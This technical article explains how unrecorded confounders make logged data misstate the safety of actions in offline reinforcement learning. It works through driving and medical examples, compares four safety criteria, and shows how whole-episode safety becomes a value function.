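# Offline-to-online safety guarantees in reinforcement learning under unobserved confounding

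## Why recorded data can misstate the safety of an action

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with repeated decisions. A program called the controller observes a situation, acts, observes the result and acts again. An offline-to-online safety guarantee is a lower bound on the probability that the controller will avoid harm. It is calculated from records of earlier decisions before the controller takes over. "Offline" refers to learning from these records, which other people or machines produced, and "online" refers to the period when the controller acts for itself.

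The guarantee depends on estimating the risk of each action correctly from the records. The estimate can be wrong if the earlier decision-makers responded to something that nobody recorded and that also affected what happened next. Statisticians call such a factor an unobserved, or latent, confounder. Confounders like this are common, since drivers respond to the feel of the road and doctors to the look of a patient. Collecting more records does not reduce the error they cause.

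### States, actions, policies and values

The *state* $X_t$ is what the controller can observe at time step $t$, such as a car's position and speed. The *action* $U_t$ is what the controller does, such as braking with a certain force. The system then moves to a new state $X_{t+1}$, partly by chance, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends at step $H$. In a Markov decision process, the standard model in the field, the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of the next state.

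A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. To compare policies, researchers attach a number, the reward, to each step and add the rewards up. The *value function* $V^\pi(x)$ is the total reward to expect from state $x$ onwards under policy $\pi$. The *Q-function* $Q^\pi(x,u)$ is the total to expect after taking action $u$ first, whatever $\pi$ would have chosen, and following $\pi$ from then on. Leaving aside the number of steps that remain, the Bellman equation links the two:

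$$Q^\pi(x,u) = r(x,u) + \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,u)\, V^\pi(x')$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward and $P(x' \mid x,u)$ is the probability that the next state is $x'$. Confounding affects the Q-function through this probability. If the probability is wrong, the Q-function is wrong too, and the error carries back from each step to the one before because the value of the next state depends on the same probabilities. A Q-value computed by treating confounded probabilities as the true ones is a *confounded Q-value*.

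A controller can learn the probabilities online, by trying out actions in the real environment, or off-policy, from data that a different decision-maker generated (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026, *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*). The rule that decision-maker followed is called the *behaviour policy*, and the analyst usually does not know it. Online learning is a poor option where a mistake can kill someone. *Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data* (Wang, Yang and Wang, 2020) names driving and personalised medicine as fields where online learning is unsafe and even unethical, while driving logs and health records are abundant.

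### The driver and the slippery road

*Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (Jing and Nakahira, 2025) illustrates the problem with a small driving simulation. A car moves along a one-dimensional road whose speed limit changes with position. At each step the driver picks one of five inputs, from hard braking (−3) to mild acceleration (+1). The road has a slipperiness between 0 and 3, which weakens the driver's input. At 3, even the hardest braking has no effect unless a random disturbance adds to it. The simulated driver can see the slipperiness. He brakes at full force nine times in ten when he is close to the speed limit on the slipperiest road, and picks all five inputs equally often when neither speed nor road is a concern. The log records position, speed and input, but not slipperiness.

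In this log, hard braking occurs mostly on slippery stretches, where braking is least effective, while gentle braking near the limit is more common on dry ones. Hard braking therefore looks less effective, and gentle braking safer, than they would be on an average stretch of road. Wang and colleagues make the same point with an icy road, where the log alone is not enough to determine whether braking causes accidents.

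Jing and Nakahira gave the log's probabilities to an existing safety method, a control barrier function, which permits only actions that keep the expected next state far enough from danger. The target was at least an 80 percent probability that the car would stay within the limit for the whole episode. The car missed this target even though the controller's actions passed the method's test.

*Causal Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Observational Data* (Zhu, Yu and Zhang, 2022) distinguishes between what the driver perceived, what the sensors stored, and what the new controller will perceive. Most offline methods assume that these are all the same. In practice, the driver may judge the road surface from the weather or hear about traffic on the radio, while the sensors record neither. If these conditions affect both the driver's actions and what the car does next, a program trained on the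 sensor data learns the wrong dynamics.

### The confounded Markov decision process

The confounded Markov decision process adds one variable, the latent confounder $W_t$, to the standard model. In Jing and Nakahira's version, each step runs as follows.

1. The confounder takes a value $w$ with probability $P(w \mid x)$, which depends on the observed state $x$.
2. The behaviour policy, which has access to both $x$ and $w$, picks action $u$ with probability $\pi^b(u \mid x,w)$.
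3. The next state is $x'$ with probability $P(x' \mid x,u,w)$.

The records contain the states and the actions. The online policy, like the analyst, has no access to $W_t$.

The model also assumes that, given the current state, $W_t$ is independent of all earlier states, actions and confounders. This lets the observed state behave like the state of an ordinary Markov decision process, so value functions still work. The assumption is strong. A road that is icy now will probably be icy a second from now, and the assumption fails unless the recorded state includes something that accounts for this, such as location. In the driving simulation it holds by construction, since slipperiness depends only on position. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) uses a different model, in which the hidden factor keeps one value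 for the whole episode. That model is a better fit for factors such as an unrecorded trait of a patient.

To explain what goes wrong, we need to distinguish setting an action from observing it, which Judea Pearl's *do-operator* lets us do. The expression $do(u)$ means that something outside the system sets the action to $u$, regardless of what the behaviour policy would have picked. Formally, we replace the equation that determines the action with the constant $u$ and leave the other data-generating equations unchanged. $P(x' \mid x, do(u))$ is the probability of $x'$ given $x$ in this altered system, while $P(x' \mid x,u)$ is the share of cases ending in $x'$ among those where the state was $x$ and the behaviour policy chose $u$.

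The second of these is what the records supply. Wang and colleagues and Jing and Nakahira both give it in this form:

$$P_{\text{offline}}(x' \mid x,u) = \frac{\sum_w P(w \mid x)\; \pi^b(u \mid x,w)\; P(x' \mid x,u,w)}{\sum_w P(w \mid x)\; \pi^b(u \mid x,w)}$$

A controller that sets the action itself faces a simpler expression:

$$P_{\text{online}}(x' \mid x,u) = P(x' \mid x, do(u)) = \sum_w P(w \mid x)\; P(x' \mid x,u,w)$$

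Both formulas average $P(x' \mid x,u,w)$ over the possible values of the confounder, but they use different weights. The online formula weights each value $w$ by $P(w \mid x)$, which is how common that condition is in state $x$. The offline formula multiplies this weight by $\pi^b(u \mid x,w)$, the frequency with which the earlier decision-maker took action $u$ under that condition, and then rescales the weights to add up to one. By Bayes' rule, the rescaled weight equals $P(w \mid x,u)$, the distribution of the confounder among the logged cases with action $u$ in state $x$. When $u$ is hard braking, the road is slippery in most of those cases.

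Subtracting one formula from the other gives the error exactly:

$$P_{\text{offline}}(x' \mid x,u) - P_{\text{online}}(x' \mid x,u) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_W\!\left[\,P(x' \mid x,u,W),\; \pi^b(u \mid x,W)\,\right]}{P(u \mid x)}$$

The covariance is taken over the confounder $W$ in state $x$, and $P(u \mid x)$ is the overall frequency of action $u$ in that state. The error is zero if the decision-maker ignored $W$, or if $W$ does not affect the next state once $x$ and $u$ are given. If $x'$ is a safe state, the recorded safety of an action is too high whenever people favoured the action in conditions where it tends to end well. For example, competent people save a risky manoeuvre for moments when it is harmless. The recorded safety can also be too low, as with hard braking when a driver brakes hardest on ice, where every option is dangerous.

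### A worked example

Jing and Nakahira give a small example in an appendix, with two states, 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe), and two actions, 0 and 1. Once the system enters the unsafe state, it stays there. In the safe state, what happens depends on a confounder that is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Condition | Probability | Next state safe after action 0 | Next state safe after action 1 | Behaviour policy takes action 1 |
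|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W=0$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | half the time |
| $W=1$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | never |

Action 1 is harmless when $W=0$ and nearly always causes harm when $W=1$. The decision-maker can see $W$ and never takes action 1 when $W=1$.

For action 1 the offline formula gives

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1 \;+\; 0.5 \times 0 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.5 \;+\; 0.5 \times 0} = \frac{0.25}{0.25} = 1$$

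while the online formula gives $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.55$. The term for $W=1$, where all the danger lies, has dropped out of the offline calculation because its weight is zero.

Jing and Nakahira stop at action 1, but the same numbers settle action 0. Offline, its probability of safety is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 \;+\; 0.5 \times 1 \times 1}{0.5 \times 0.5 \;+\; 0.5 \times 1} = \frac{0.725}{0.75} \approx 0.967$$

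and online it is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.95$.

| | Recorded safety | Safety when the controller sets the action |
|---|---|---|
| Action 0 | 0.967 | 0.95 |
| Action 1 | 1 | 0.55 |

In the log, action 1 has no failures and so appears safer than action 0. But when the actions are used, action 1 fails 45 times in 100, compared with 5 in 100 for action 0.

Of 1,000 visits to the safe state, 500 fall under each condition. The log will contain about 250 uses of action 1, all under $W=0$ and all safe, and 750 uses of action 0, of which 25 end in the unsafe state. These figures are accurate, but they describe only the occasions on which a well-informed person chose each action, and the controller will also choose actions on other occasions.

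The gap between recorded and true safety widens over several steps, so an error that is tolerable for one step may not be tolerable over an episode. According to the recorded figure, a controller that keeps taking action 1 would stay safe forever, but its true chance of still being safe after five steps is about 5 percent ($0.55^5$). With action 0, the chance of still being safe after five steps is 84 percent based on the recorded figure, while the true chance is 77 percent.

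Copying the earlier decision-maker does not solve the problem either. In the example, the behaviour policy keeps the system safe 97.5 percent of the time, better than either action used alone, because it matches the action to the condition. A controller that reproduces its frequencies without access to $W$, taking action 1 on a random quarter of occasions, keeps the system safe only 85 percent of the time. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against this kind of cloning because the first decision-maker's safety record does not carry over to an imitator that perceives different things.

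They also describe a clinic where the records reverse the ranking of two treatments for a different reason. The confounder is the patient's age, scaled so that it is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The physician knows it, but privacy rules keep it from the controller. The physician gives treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. Patients recover under treatment 0 if their age is below 0.4, and under treatment 1 if it is below a somewhat lower threshold, say 0.3. Treatment 0 is therefore better, because it would cure 40 percent of all patients and treatment 1 would cure 30 percent. The records show recovery rates of zero for treatment 0 and 37.5 percent for treatment 1, because the physician gave treatment 0 only to patients whom neither treatment could help. The main error here is that the records understate how good the better option is, whereas in the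 two-state example they overstate how good the worse one is. An analyst who has only the records cannot tell which of these errors, if either, is present.

### Why more records of the same kind do not help

As the log grows, the share of safe outcomes after an action converges to $P_{\text{offline}}$. Suppose the analyst of the two-state example has 250 uses of action 1, all safe. A standard 95 percent upper confidence limit on the risk of failure is then about 1.2 percent. With 25,000 uses, all safe, the limit falls to about 0.012 percent, but the actual risk is still 45 percent.

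Pace and colleagues distinguish this error from the two kinds of uncertainty that statisticians usually consider: randomness in the environment and imprecision from limited data. Confounding adds a third kind, which they call delphic uncertainty. It arises because models that reproduce the recorded data equally well can assign different values to a new policy. They show that this uncertainty remains with unlimited data, even in an environment with no randomness.

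More powerful learning methods do not remove the error either. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the usual methods assume there is no unmeasured confounder, often without stating it. They illustrate the problem with the video game Pong. A strong program played with a full view of the screen, and the learners then received recordings in which a mask hid the opponent and the score. The strong player tends to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so centre shots look better in the masked recordings than they are. Two deep Q-networks (neural networks that estimate the Q-function) failed to learn an effective policy from these recordings. Confounding is not the whole explanation, because the mask itself makes the game hard, and a third network that played the masked game directly, without recordings,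 also failed. Still, Li and colleagues report that adding the recordings hurt learning.

Confounding is also easy to confuse with a separate problem, a shortage of records for some action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates this shortage with the task of deciding when to replace an engine. The task has four combinations of state and action, one of which never occurs in the data. If the estimate for the missing combination is ten units too high, the estimates for the other three can be off by 7.4 to 9.0 units, on true values of about 4 to 5, and still satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on every recorded combination. Obtaining some records of the missing combination fixes this problem.

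In the two-state example, the log contains every combination of safe state and action, and action 1 makes up a quarter of it. But the log has no cases of action 1 under $W=1$, and counts cannot reveal this gap because $W$ is not recorded. The recorded safety can be wrong even when the gap is not complete. If the decision-maker takes action 1 by mistake in 5 percent of the cases with $W=1$, the recorded safety of action 1 drops from 1 to about 0.92. This ranks the two actions correctly, but it is still far from the true value of 0.55. The recorded value matches the true one only when the decision-maker takes action 1 equally often whether or not $W=1$.

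The size of the error depends on how closely past choices followed the confounder. The survey tests this in a simulated shop, where a retailer offers promotions more readily when consumer sentiment is good, and good sentiment goes with market conditions that favour sales even without a promotion. A promotion's true chance of moving a customer one stage closer to buying is 0.615. An estimate from the raw records is correct if the retailer ignores sentiment, but the probabilities in the set-up imply a recorded figure of about 0.68 if the retailer follows sentiment as strongly as the simulation allows. Over 20 runs of 2,000 customer histories each, the bias in the estimated value grew steadily with the strength of the confounding, and the Bellman equation compounded the error from each step. Outside a simulation, an analyst working from a real log does not know how strong the confounding is.

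If a coin toss decided the action, there would be no link between $W$ and $U$, and the offline formula would reduce to the online one. *Markov Decision Processes with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2016) notes that the purpose of randomisation is to remove the influence of unobserved confounders. But randomising can cause the accidents that a safety guarantee is meant to prevent. In the two-state example, it means taking action 1 half the time when $W=1$, with a 90 percent chance of failure each time. The alternative is to use knowledge from outside the action log. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) states that, for a single decision, the observed variables do not in general determine the effect of an action without further causal assumptions or auxiliary information. One useful kind of auxiliary information is a mediator,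 a recorded variable through which the action has all of its effect on the next state.

### Where the model came from

Bareinboim and colleagues trace the idea of an intervention that overrides a system's own mechanism to Jerzy Neyman's work on randomised experiments in 1923 and Trygve Haavelmo's econometrics in 1943. Pearl's general graphical treatment followed in the 1990s. The idea entered the study of sequential decisions through the simplest case, the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among a few options and there is no state to track. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015) observed in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* that when a confounder is unmeasured, data collected by passively watching choices generally differ from data collected by actively making them.

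A year later, Zhang and Bareinboim extended the observation to Markov decision processes. In their example, a physician considers a patient's mood and socioeconomic status when prescribing a drug, but the hospital database records neither. They proved that the observed state keeps its Markov property in such a model. Their main aim, though, was for a learner to use the physician's first inclination, which carries information about the hidden factors.

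Wang and colleagues put the model in the episodic form described here, with a new confounder at each step that depends on the observed state, and compared the offline and online probabilities. They wanted to reduce the number of online trials a learner needs. In the same year, Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, studied the problem in partially observable models, where the state itself is hidden, and warned that evaluating a policy from such data can produce arbitrarily large errors.

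Wang and colleagues treat the confounded model as a simplified partially observable one, while Zhang and Bareinboim call the two complementary, because a state can be hidden without confounding anything. Both groups agree that the observed states still form a Markov process in the confounded model but generally do not in the partially observable one, and this is the difference that matters for calculation. Jing and Nakahira rely on this Markov property when they apply the confounded model to safe control, where the quantity of interest is the probability of completing the whole episode without harm rather than a sum of rewards.

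## What counts as safe, and how safety becomes a value function

Researchers use "safety" to mean several quantities, including the probability of completing a whole episode without harm. Four criteria are common, and a policy can meet one but fail another. They also require different information from the records. Three concern how a policy performs across many episodes, while the fourth concerns what would have happened to the same person under a different action.

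### Four safety criteria

The whole-episode criterion starts from a safe set $\mathcal{C}$, such as all combinations of position and speed that respect the speed limit. The state must stay in this set from start to finish with high probability:

$$\mathbb{P}^\pi(X_0 \in \mathcal{C},\, X_1 \in \mathcal{C},\, \dots,\, X_H \in \mathcal{C}) \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ applies to the whole episode, not to each step. A single step outside the set counts as a failure.

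The cost-budget criterion attaches a cost $c(x,u)$ to each step, for example 1 for every step in an unsafe state, and limits the expected total:

$$\mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t\, c(X_t,U_t)\Big] \le \kappa$$

Here $\kappa$ is the budget, and the discount factor $\gamma \le 1$ gives later costs less weight. A Markov decision process with such a limit is a *constrained Markov decision process*, a model usually credited to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) count it among the most popular formulations and find that most work on learning safe policies from fixed records uses it.

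The baseline criterion requires a new policy to do no worse than the one now in use. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard form, known as safe policy improvement:

$$\Pr\big(J(\pi) \ge J(\pi^b) - \zeta\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

$J$ is the expected total reward and $\zeta$ is a permitted shortfall. The probability comes from randomness in how the records were collected, not from events during an episode. Galesloot and colleagues note that this criterion guarantees no minimum level of safety, because it assumes the old policy is safe. One well-known algorithm keeps the old policy's behaviour wherever the records contain too few examples of an action, so any danger in that behaviour remains.

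Confounding can make this criterion impossible to meet. In the two-state example, the one-step safety of a controller without access to $W$ is at least 2.5 percentage points below the behaviour policy's, so the controller fails the criterion unless the permitted shortfall is at least that large.

The individual-harm criterion compares two outcomes for the same person. Let $Y(u)$ be the *potential outcome* under action $u$, meaning the outcome that the person would have if the action were $u$. For a treatment that either works or fails, *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) states the criterion as

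$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y(\pi(X)) < Y(0)\big) \le \alpha$$

where action 0 means no treatment. The left-hand side is the *harm rate*, the share of people who fare worse under the policy than they would have fared untreated.

### A numerical comparison

Suppose a delivery company compares two new driving policies with its current one over ten-step trips. It wants at least 90 percent of trips to have no unsafe steps, and it sets a budget of 0.4 unsafe steps per trip on average, without discounting.

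| | Policy A | Policy B | Current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips with an unsafe step | 5 in 100 | 30 in 100 | 40 in 100 |
| Unsafe steps in each such trip | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability of a fully safe trip | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Expected unsafe steps per trip | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Meets the whole-episode criterion (0.90) | yes | no | no |
| Meets the cost budget (0.4) | no | yes | no |
| More fully safe trips than now | yes | yes | – |
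| Trips harmed relative to the current policy | 0 to 5 in 100 | 0 to 30 in 100 | – |

Policy A meets the whole-episode criterion but exceeds the budget, while policy B stays within the budget but does not meet the whole-episode criterion. Both are better than the current policy, although B still fails on three trips in ten.

The last row gives ranges because the failure rates do not determine the harm rate. The 30 trips that go wrong under policy B may all be trips that would have gone wrong anyway, in which case B harms nobody. Or they may be 30 of the 60 trips that the current policy would have completed safely. If the company tolerates harm on 10 trips in 100, A passes in every case, but whether B passes depends on how many of its 30 failures the current policy would have avoided, which the table cannot show.

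A sufficiently small cost budget does guarantee whole-episode safety. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

$$\mathbb{P}^\pi(\text{some } X_t \notin \mathcal{C}) \;\le\; \sum_{t} \mathbb{P}^\pi(X_t \notin \mathcal{C}) \;=\; \mathbb{E}^\pi[\text{number of unsafe steps}]$$

Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to show that an undiscounted budget of $\varepsilon$ unsafe steps implies the whole-episode criterion with tolerance $\varepsilon$. Enforcing the criterion this way is conservative. The company would have to cut its budget from 0.4 to 0.1, which rules out policy A even though A comfortably meets the 90 percent target. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) likewise note that a suitable cost can imply the probability constraint without being equivalent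 to it.

Damage can also vary widely between episodes even when its average is within the limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) describes a small problem in which each move to the left brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and a move to the right ends the damage. If expected damage may not exceed $c$, the best policy goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$ each time. For $c=5$, that probability is 5/6 and average damage is 5, but one episode in six has no damage and about 13 percent have 11 units or more.

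The whole-episode criterion suits tasks where a single failure is unacceptable. Mestres and colleagues use it to teach a small drone to avoid collisions, and they estimate the probability of meeting it by running each candidate policy through many episodes. An analyst who has only records of another policy cannot run the candidates and must instead build up the probability step by step with a value function.

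### Turning the safe probability into a value

The Bellman equation works with rewards that add up over time, but safety over a whole episode is a product of per-step scores. If each step scores 1 when the state is safe and 0 when it is not, the product is 1 if every state in the episode is safe and 0 otherwise.

*Physics-informed RL for Maximal Safety Probability Estimation* (Hoshino and Nakahira, 2024) explains why taking logarithms, the usual way to turn products into sums, fails here. The logarithm of the safe probability is a sum of terms, each the logarithm of the probability of being safe at one step given safety at all earlier steps. Each term depends on the history, so it cannot serve as a reward for the current state. Storing the whole history in the state would solve this but make the state very large.

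Their alternative adds only one number to the state, and Jing and Nakahira adapt it to the confounded model. It changes the process in three ways.

1. Unsafe states become *absorbing*. The modified state $\hat X_t$ follows the online probabilities as long as it is safe. Once it is unsafe, it never changes again.
2. A countdown $K_t$ joins the state. It starts at the number of steps remaining and falls by one at each step.
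3. The reward is 1 if the countdown has reached zero and the state is safe, and 0 otherwise: $r(x,k) = \mathbf{1}\{k=0\}\,\mathbf{1}\{x\in\mathcal{C}\}$.

Without absorbing states, a car that broke the limit mid-trip and then slowed down would still collect the reward. Policy B, whose lapses last one step, could score close to 1 instead of 0.70. The countdown is necessary because a car near the limit is safer with one step to go than with ten.

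The value of being in state $x$ with $k$ steps left is the expected sum of these rewards:

$$V^\pi(x,k) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{\tau=0}^{k} r(\hat X_\tau, K_\tau)\,\Big|\,\hat X_0 = x,\, K_0 = k\Big]$$

Write $\Psi^\pi(x,t)$ for the long-term safe probability, that is, the probability that $X_t,\dots,X_H$ are all safe, given $X_t=x$, when policy $\pi$ sets the actions and the next states follow the online probabilities. Jing and Nakahira's Proposition 3.1 states that the two are equal:

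$$V^\pi(x,k) = \Psi^\pi(x,H-k)$$

The proof has three steps.

- The reward is zero until the countdown reaches zero, which happens at $\tau=k$. Only one term of the sum can therefore differ from zero, and $V^\pi(x,k)$ is the probability that $\hat X_k$ is safe.
- In the modified process, $\hat X_k$ is safe exactly when all of $\hat X_0,\dots,\hat X_k$ are safe, because an unsafe state at any earlier point would have persisted to the end. $V^\pi(x,k)$ is therefore the probability that the modified process is safe throughout.
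- The modified and the real process differ only in what they do after reaching an unsafe state. Any sequence of safe states has the same probability in both, and sequences that contain an unsafe state count for nothing in either. The probability of being safe throughout is therefore the same in the real process. With $k$ steps left the time is $H-k$, so this probability is $\Psi^\pi(x,H-k)$. ∎

The long-term safe probability in this form is the *safety value*. It obeys an ordinary Bellman equation, with no reward until the end. For a safe state and $k \ge 1$,

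$$Q^\pi(x,k,u) = \sum_{x'} P_{\text{online}}(x' \mid x,u)\, V^\pi(x',k-1), \qquad V^\pi(x,k) = \sum_u \pi(u \mid x,k)\, Q^\pi(x,k,u)$$

The calculation works backwards from $V^\pi(x,0)$, which is 1 for a safe state and 0 for an unsafe one. Unsafe states have value 0 throughout. The Q-function gives the probability of finishing safely if the controller takes action $u$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Jing and Nakahira later use this probability to limit the controller's actions.

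In the two-state example, suppose five steps are left and $\pi$ always takes action 0. The chance of finishing safely is 0.77, as before, if action 0 is taken now, and $0.55 \times 0.95^4 \approx 0.45$ if action 1 is taken now. The recorded probabilities instead give 0.84 for action 0 and 0.87 for action 1. Choosing the action with the higher confounded Q-value therefore nearly halves the true chance of finishing safely.

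### Relabelling the records

There are no records of the modified process, because real cars do not freeze when they break the speed limit. Jing and Nakahira create these records by editing the existing ones, one episode at a time.

1. Copy the first recorded state and attach the countdown $H$.
2. Check whether the latest relabelled state is safe. If it is, copy the next recorded state. If not, repeat the unsafe state.
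3. Attach the countdown $H-t-1$ to the new state, and go back to the second instruction until the countdown reaches zero.

The recorded actions stay as they are. After an unsafe state they no longer affect anything, because the modified process has stopped moving.

Line 13 of the printed algorithm pairs the new countdown with the current state, $\hat X_t$, which is evidently a slip for the next state, $\hat X_{t+1}$. The difference matters when a trip goes wrong at the very end, as the following trips with a speed limit of 3 show.

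| | $t=0$ | $t=1$ | $t=2$ | $t=3$ | $t=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Trip 1, recorded speed | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Trip 1, relabelled | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Trip 2, recorded speed | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Trip 2, relabelled | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Trip 2, with line 13 as printed | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Both trips broke the limit and should earn a reward of 0. Trip 1 ended at a legal speed, but relabelling carries its violation forward to the end. With line 13 as printed, every state arrives one step late, so trip 2 ends at a speed of 3 and earns a reward of 1. The printed version would therefore miss every failure that occurs at the last step and overstate safety.

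Relabelling puts the records into the right form but does not remove the confounding. The relabelled episodes still follow the offline probabilities wherever the state is safe, so an analyst who fits a Q-function directly to them gets the misleading figures of 0.84 and 0.87.

### Why results for reward also apply to cost

A cost budget leads to the same kind of equation. Replacing the reward with the cost, and leaving out the number of steps remaining and the discount factor, gives

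$$Q_c^\pi(x,u) = c(x,u) + \sum_{x'} P_{\text{online}}(x' \mid x,u)\, V_c^\pi(x')$$

The policy and the transition probabilities are the same as before. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to treat records containing both rewards and costs as records of any process with the same transitions and a reward computed from the two. Its algorithm replaces each recorded reward $r$ with $r - \lambda(c - (1-\gamma)\kappa)$, where $\lambda$ is a weight on cost, and passes the modified records to a standard offline learning method. It then adjusts $\lambda$ and repeats.

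With confounded records, a proof that the data determine a policy's expected reward also applies to its expected cost, provided the proof's assumptions hold for the cost, which is not guaranteed. If the cost of a repair depends on an unrecorded fault, for example, the average recorded cost of an action is misleading in the same way as the recorded next state, and it needs the same correction. For the safety value, only the transition probabilities need correcting, because its reward is a known function of the recorded state and the countdown.

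The whole-episode criterion is itself a cost budget on the enlarged state. If the only cost is 1 for ending the countdown in an unsafe state, the expected cost is $1 - V^\pi(x,H)$, and limiting it to $\varepsilon$ gives exactly the whole-episode criterion. The earlier inequality is more conservative than necessary because it assigns a cost to every unsafe step on the original state.

### Harm to individuals

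The individual-harm criterion does not fit this scheme because it depends on two outcomes for the same person, and nobody can observe both. Li, Wu and Shi (2026) apply it to sequential decisions in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their opening example has four patients who can have surgery or medication at each of two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30, but averaged over the two stages it leaves half of the patients worse off than medication would have. Surgery at the first stage and medication at the second gives a total of 29 and lowers the harm rate from one half to one quarter.

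For a state $x$, an action $u$ and a reference action $u'$, they define the harm rate as

$$\mathrm{HR}(x;u,u') = \mathbb{P}\big(Y_t(u) < Y_t(u') \mid X_t = x\big)$$

A companion measure, the harm value, averages how much people lose rather than measuring how often they lose. The comparison covers the outcome at one step, so it does not compare a patient's later course with the one that would have followed the reference action.

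Their method subtracts a penalty of $\beta$ times the estimated harm rate from every recorded outcome. It then runs fitted Q-iteration, a standard procedure that repeatedly fits a Q-function to the recorded rewards plus the estimated value of the next state.

Estimating the harm rate takes strong assumptions. Besides the usual Markov conditions, Li, Wu and Shi assume that there are no unmeasured confounders, so that the records give the correct distribution of outcomes under each action. They also assume a *copula*, a formula that joins two separate distributions into a joint one. With a Gaussian copula and outcomes that follow a normal distribution, the harm rate is

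$$\mathrm{HR}(x;u,u') = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r(x,u') - r(x,u)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x,u) + \sigma^2(x,u') - 2\rho\,\sigma(x,u)\,\sigma(x,u')}}\right)$$

where $r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's two potential outcomes. No amount of data reveals $\rho$. Suppose an action raises the mean outcome by 1 and the standard deviation is 1 under either action. The harm rate is then 24 percent if $\rho=0$, 16 percent if $\rho=0.5$ and zero if $\rho=1$. Li, Wu and Shi recommend trying a range of values.

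They prove two main results. The first bounds how far the learned policy falls short of the best policy for the penalised objective. This bound has separate terms for errors in the estimated harm rate, limited data and stopping the iteration early. The harm-rate term grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 at the discount factor of 0.9 used in their experiments. If the chosen $\rho$ is wrong, this term does not vanish as the records accumulate. The second result bounds the difference in harm between the learned policy and that same best policy, and is tighter when actions rarely have nearly equal values. It does not guarantee that harm stays below a limit set in advance.

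In a simulation with a linear model, ignoring harm gave an average outcome of 2.304 and an average harm of 0.126. A penalty of $\beta=0.1$ reduced harm to 0.070 and lowered the outcome only slightly, to 2.264. (The main text gives $\beta=0.5$ for this result, but the supplementary tables list it under $\beta=0.1$.) Heavier penalties lowered the outcome much more, for a smaller further reduction in harm. Between $\beta=0.5$ and $\beta=0.9$, harm stayed at 0.043 while the outcome fell from 1.712 to 0.981.

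The second test used records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four drug combinations. The historical treatment policy had an estimated outcome of 3.345 and a harm rate of 0.383. The policy that ignored harm reached 6.063 with a harm rate of 0.268. With $\rho=0$ and $\beta=5$, the harm-aware policy reached 5.112 with a harm rate of 0.081. Across all nine combinations of $\rho$ and $\beta$, the harm-aware policy's harm rate was 51 to 76 percent lower than that of the policy that ignored harm, and its outcome was 6 to 19 percent lower. The harm rates reported for the comparison policies do not change with $\rho$, although the formula makes them depend on it, so these results are weak evidence on how much the choice of $\rho$ matters.

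Researchers disagree about whether individual harm is the right thing to limit. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, argue that comparing treatments by individual harm can rank them in a circle. Their hypothetical tuberculosis example scores outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (cured without side effects).

| | Outcomes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest | 3.5 |
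| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest | 3.5 |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switched treatment whenever benefit was at least as common as harm would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which leave most patients worse off than no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare expected utilities, which always give a consistent ranking and which a randomised trial can estimate. This objection to counting benefits and harms has less force when there are only two options and a clear default. The 2026 framework in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* covers the harder setting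 of several treatments and a policy already in use.

Even a perfect randomised trial can only bound the harm rate, because it measures how often each treatment fails but not whether the treatments fail the same people. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) gives the narrowest possible bounds for binary outcomes, again assuming the records include every confounder.

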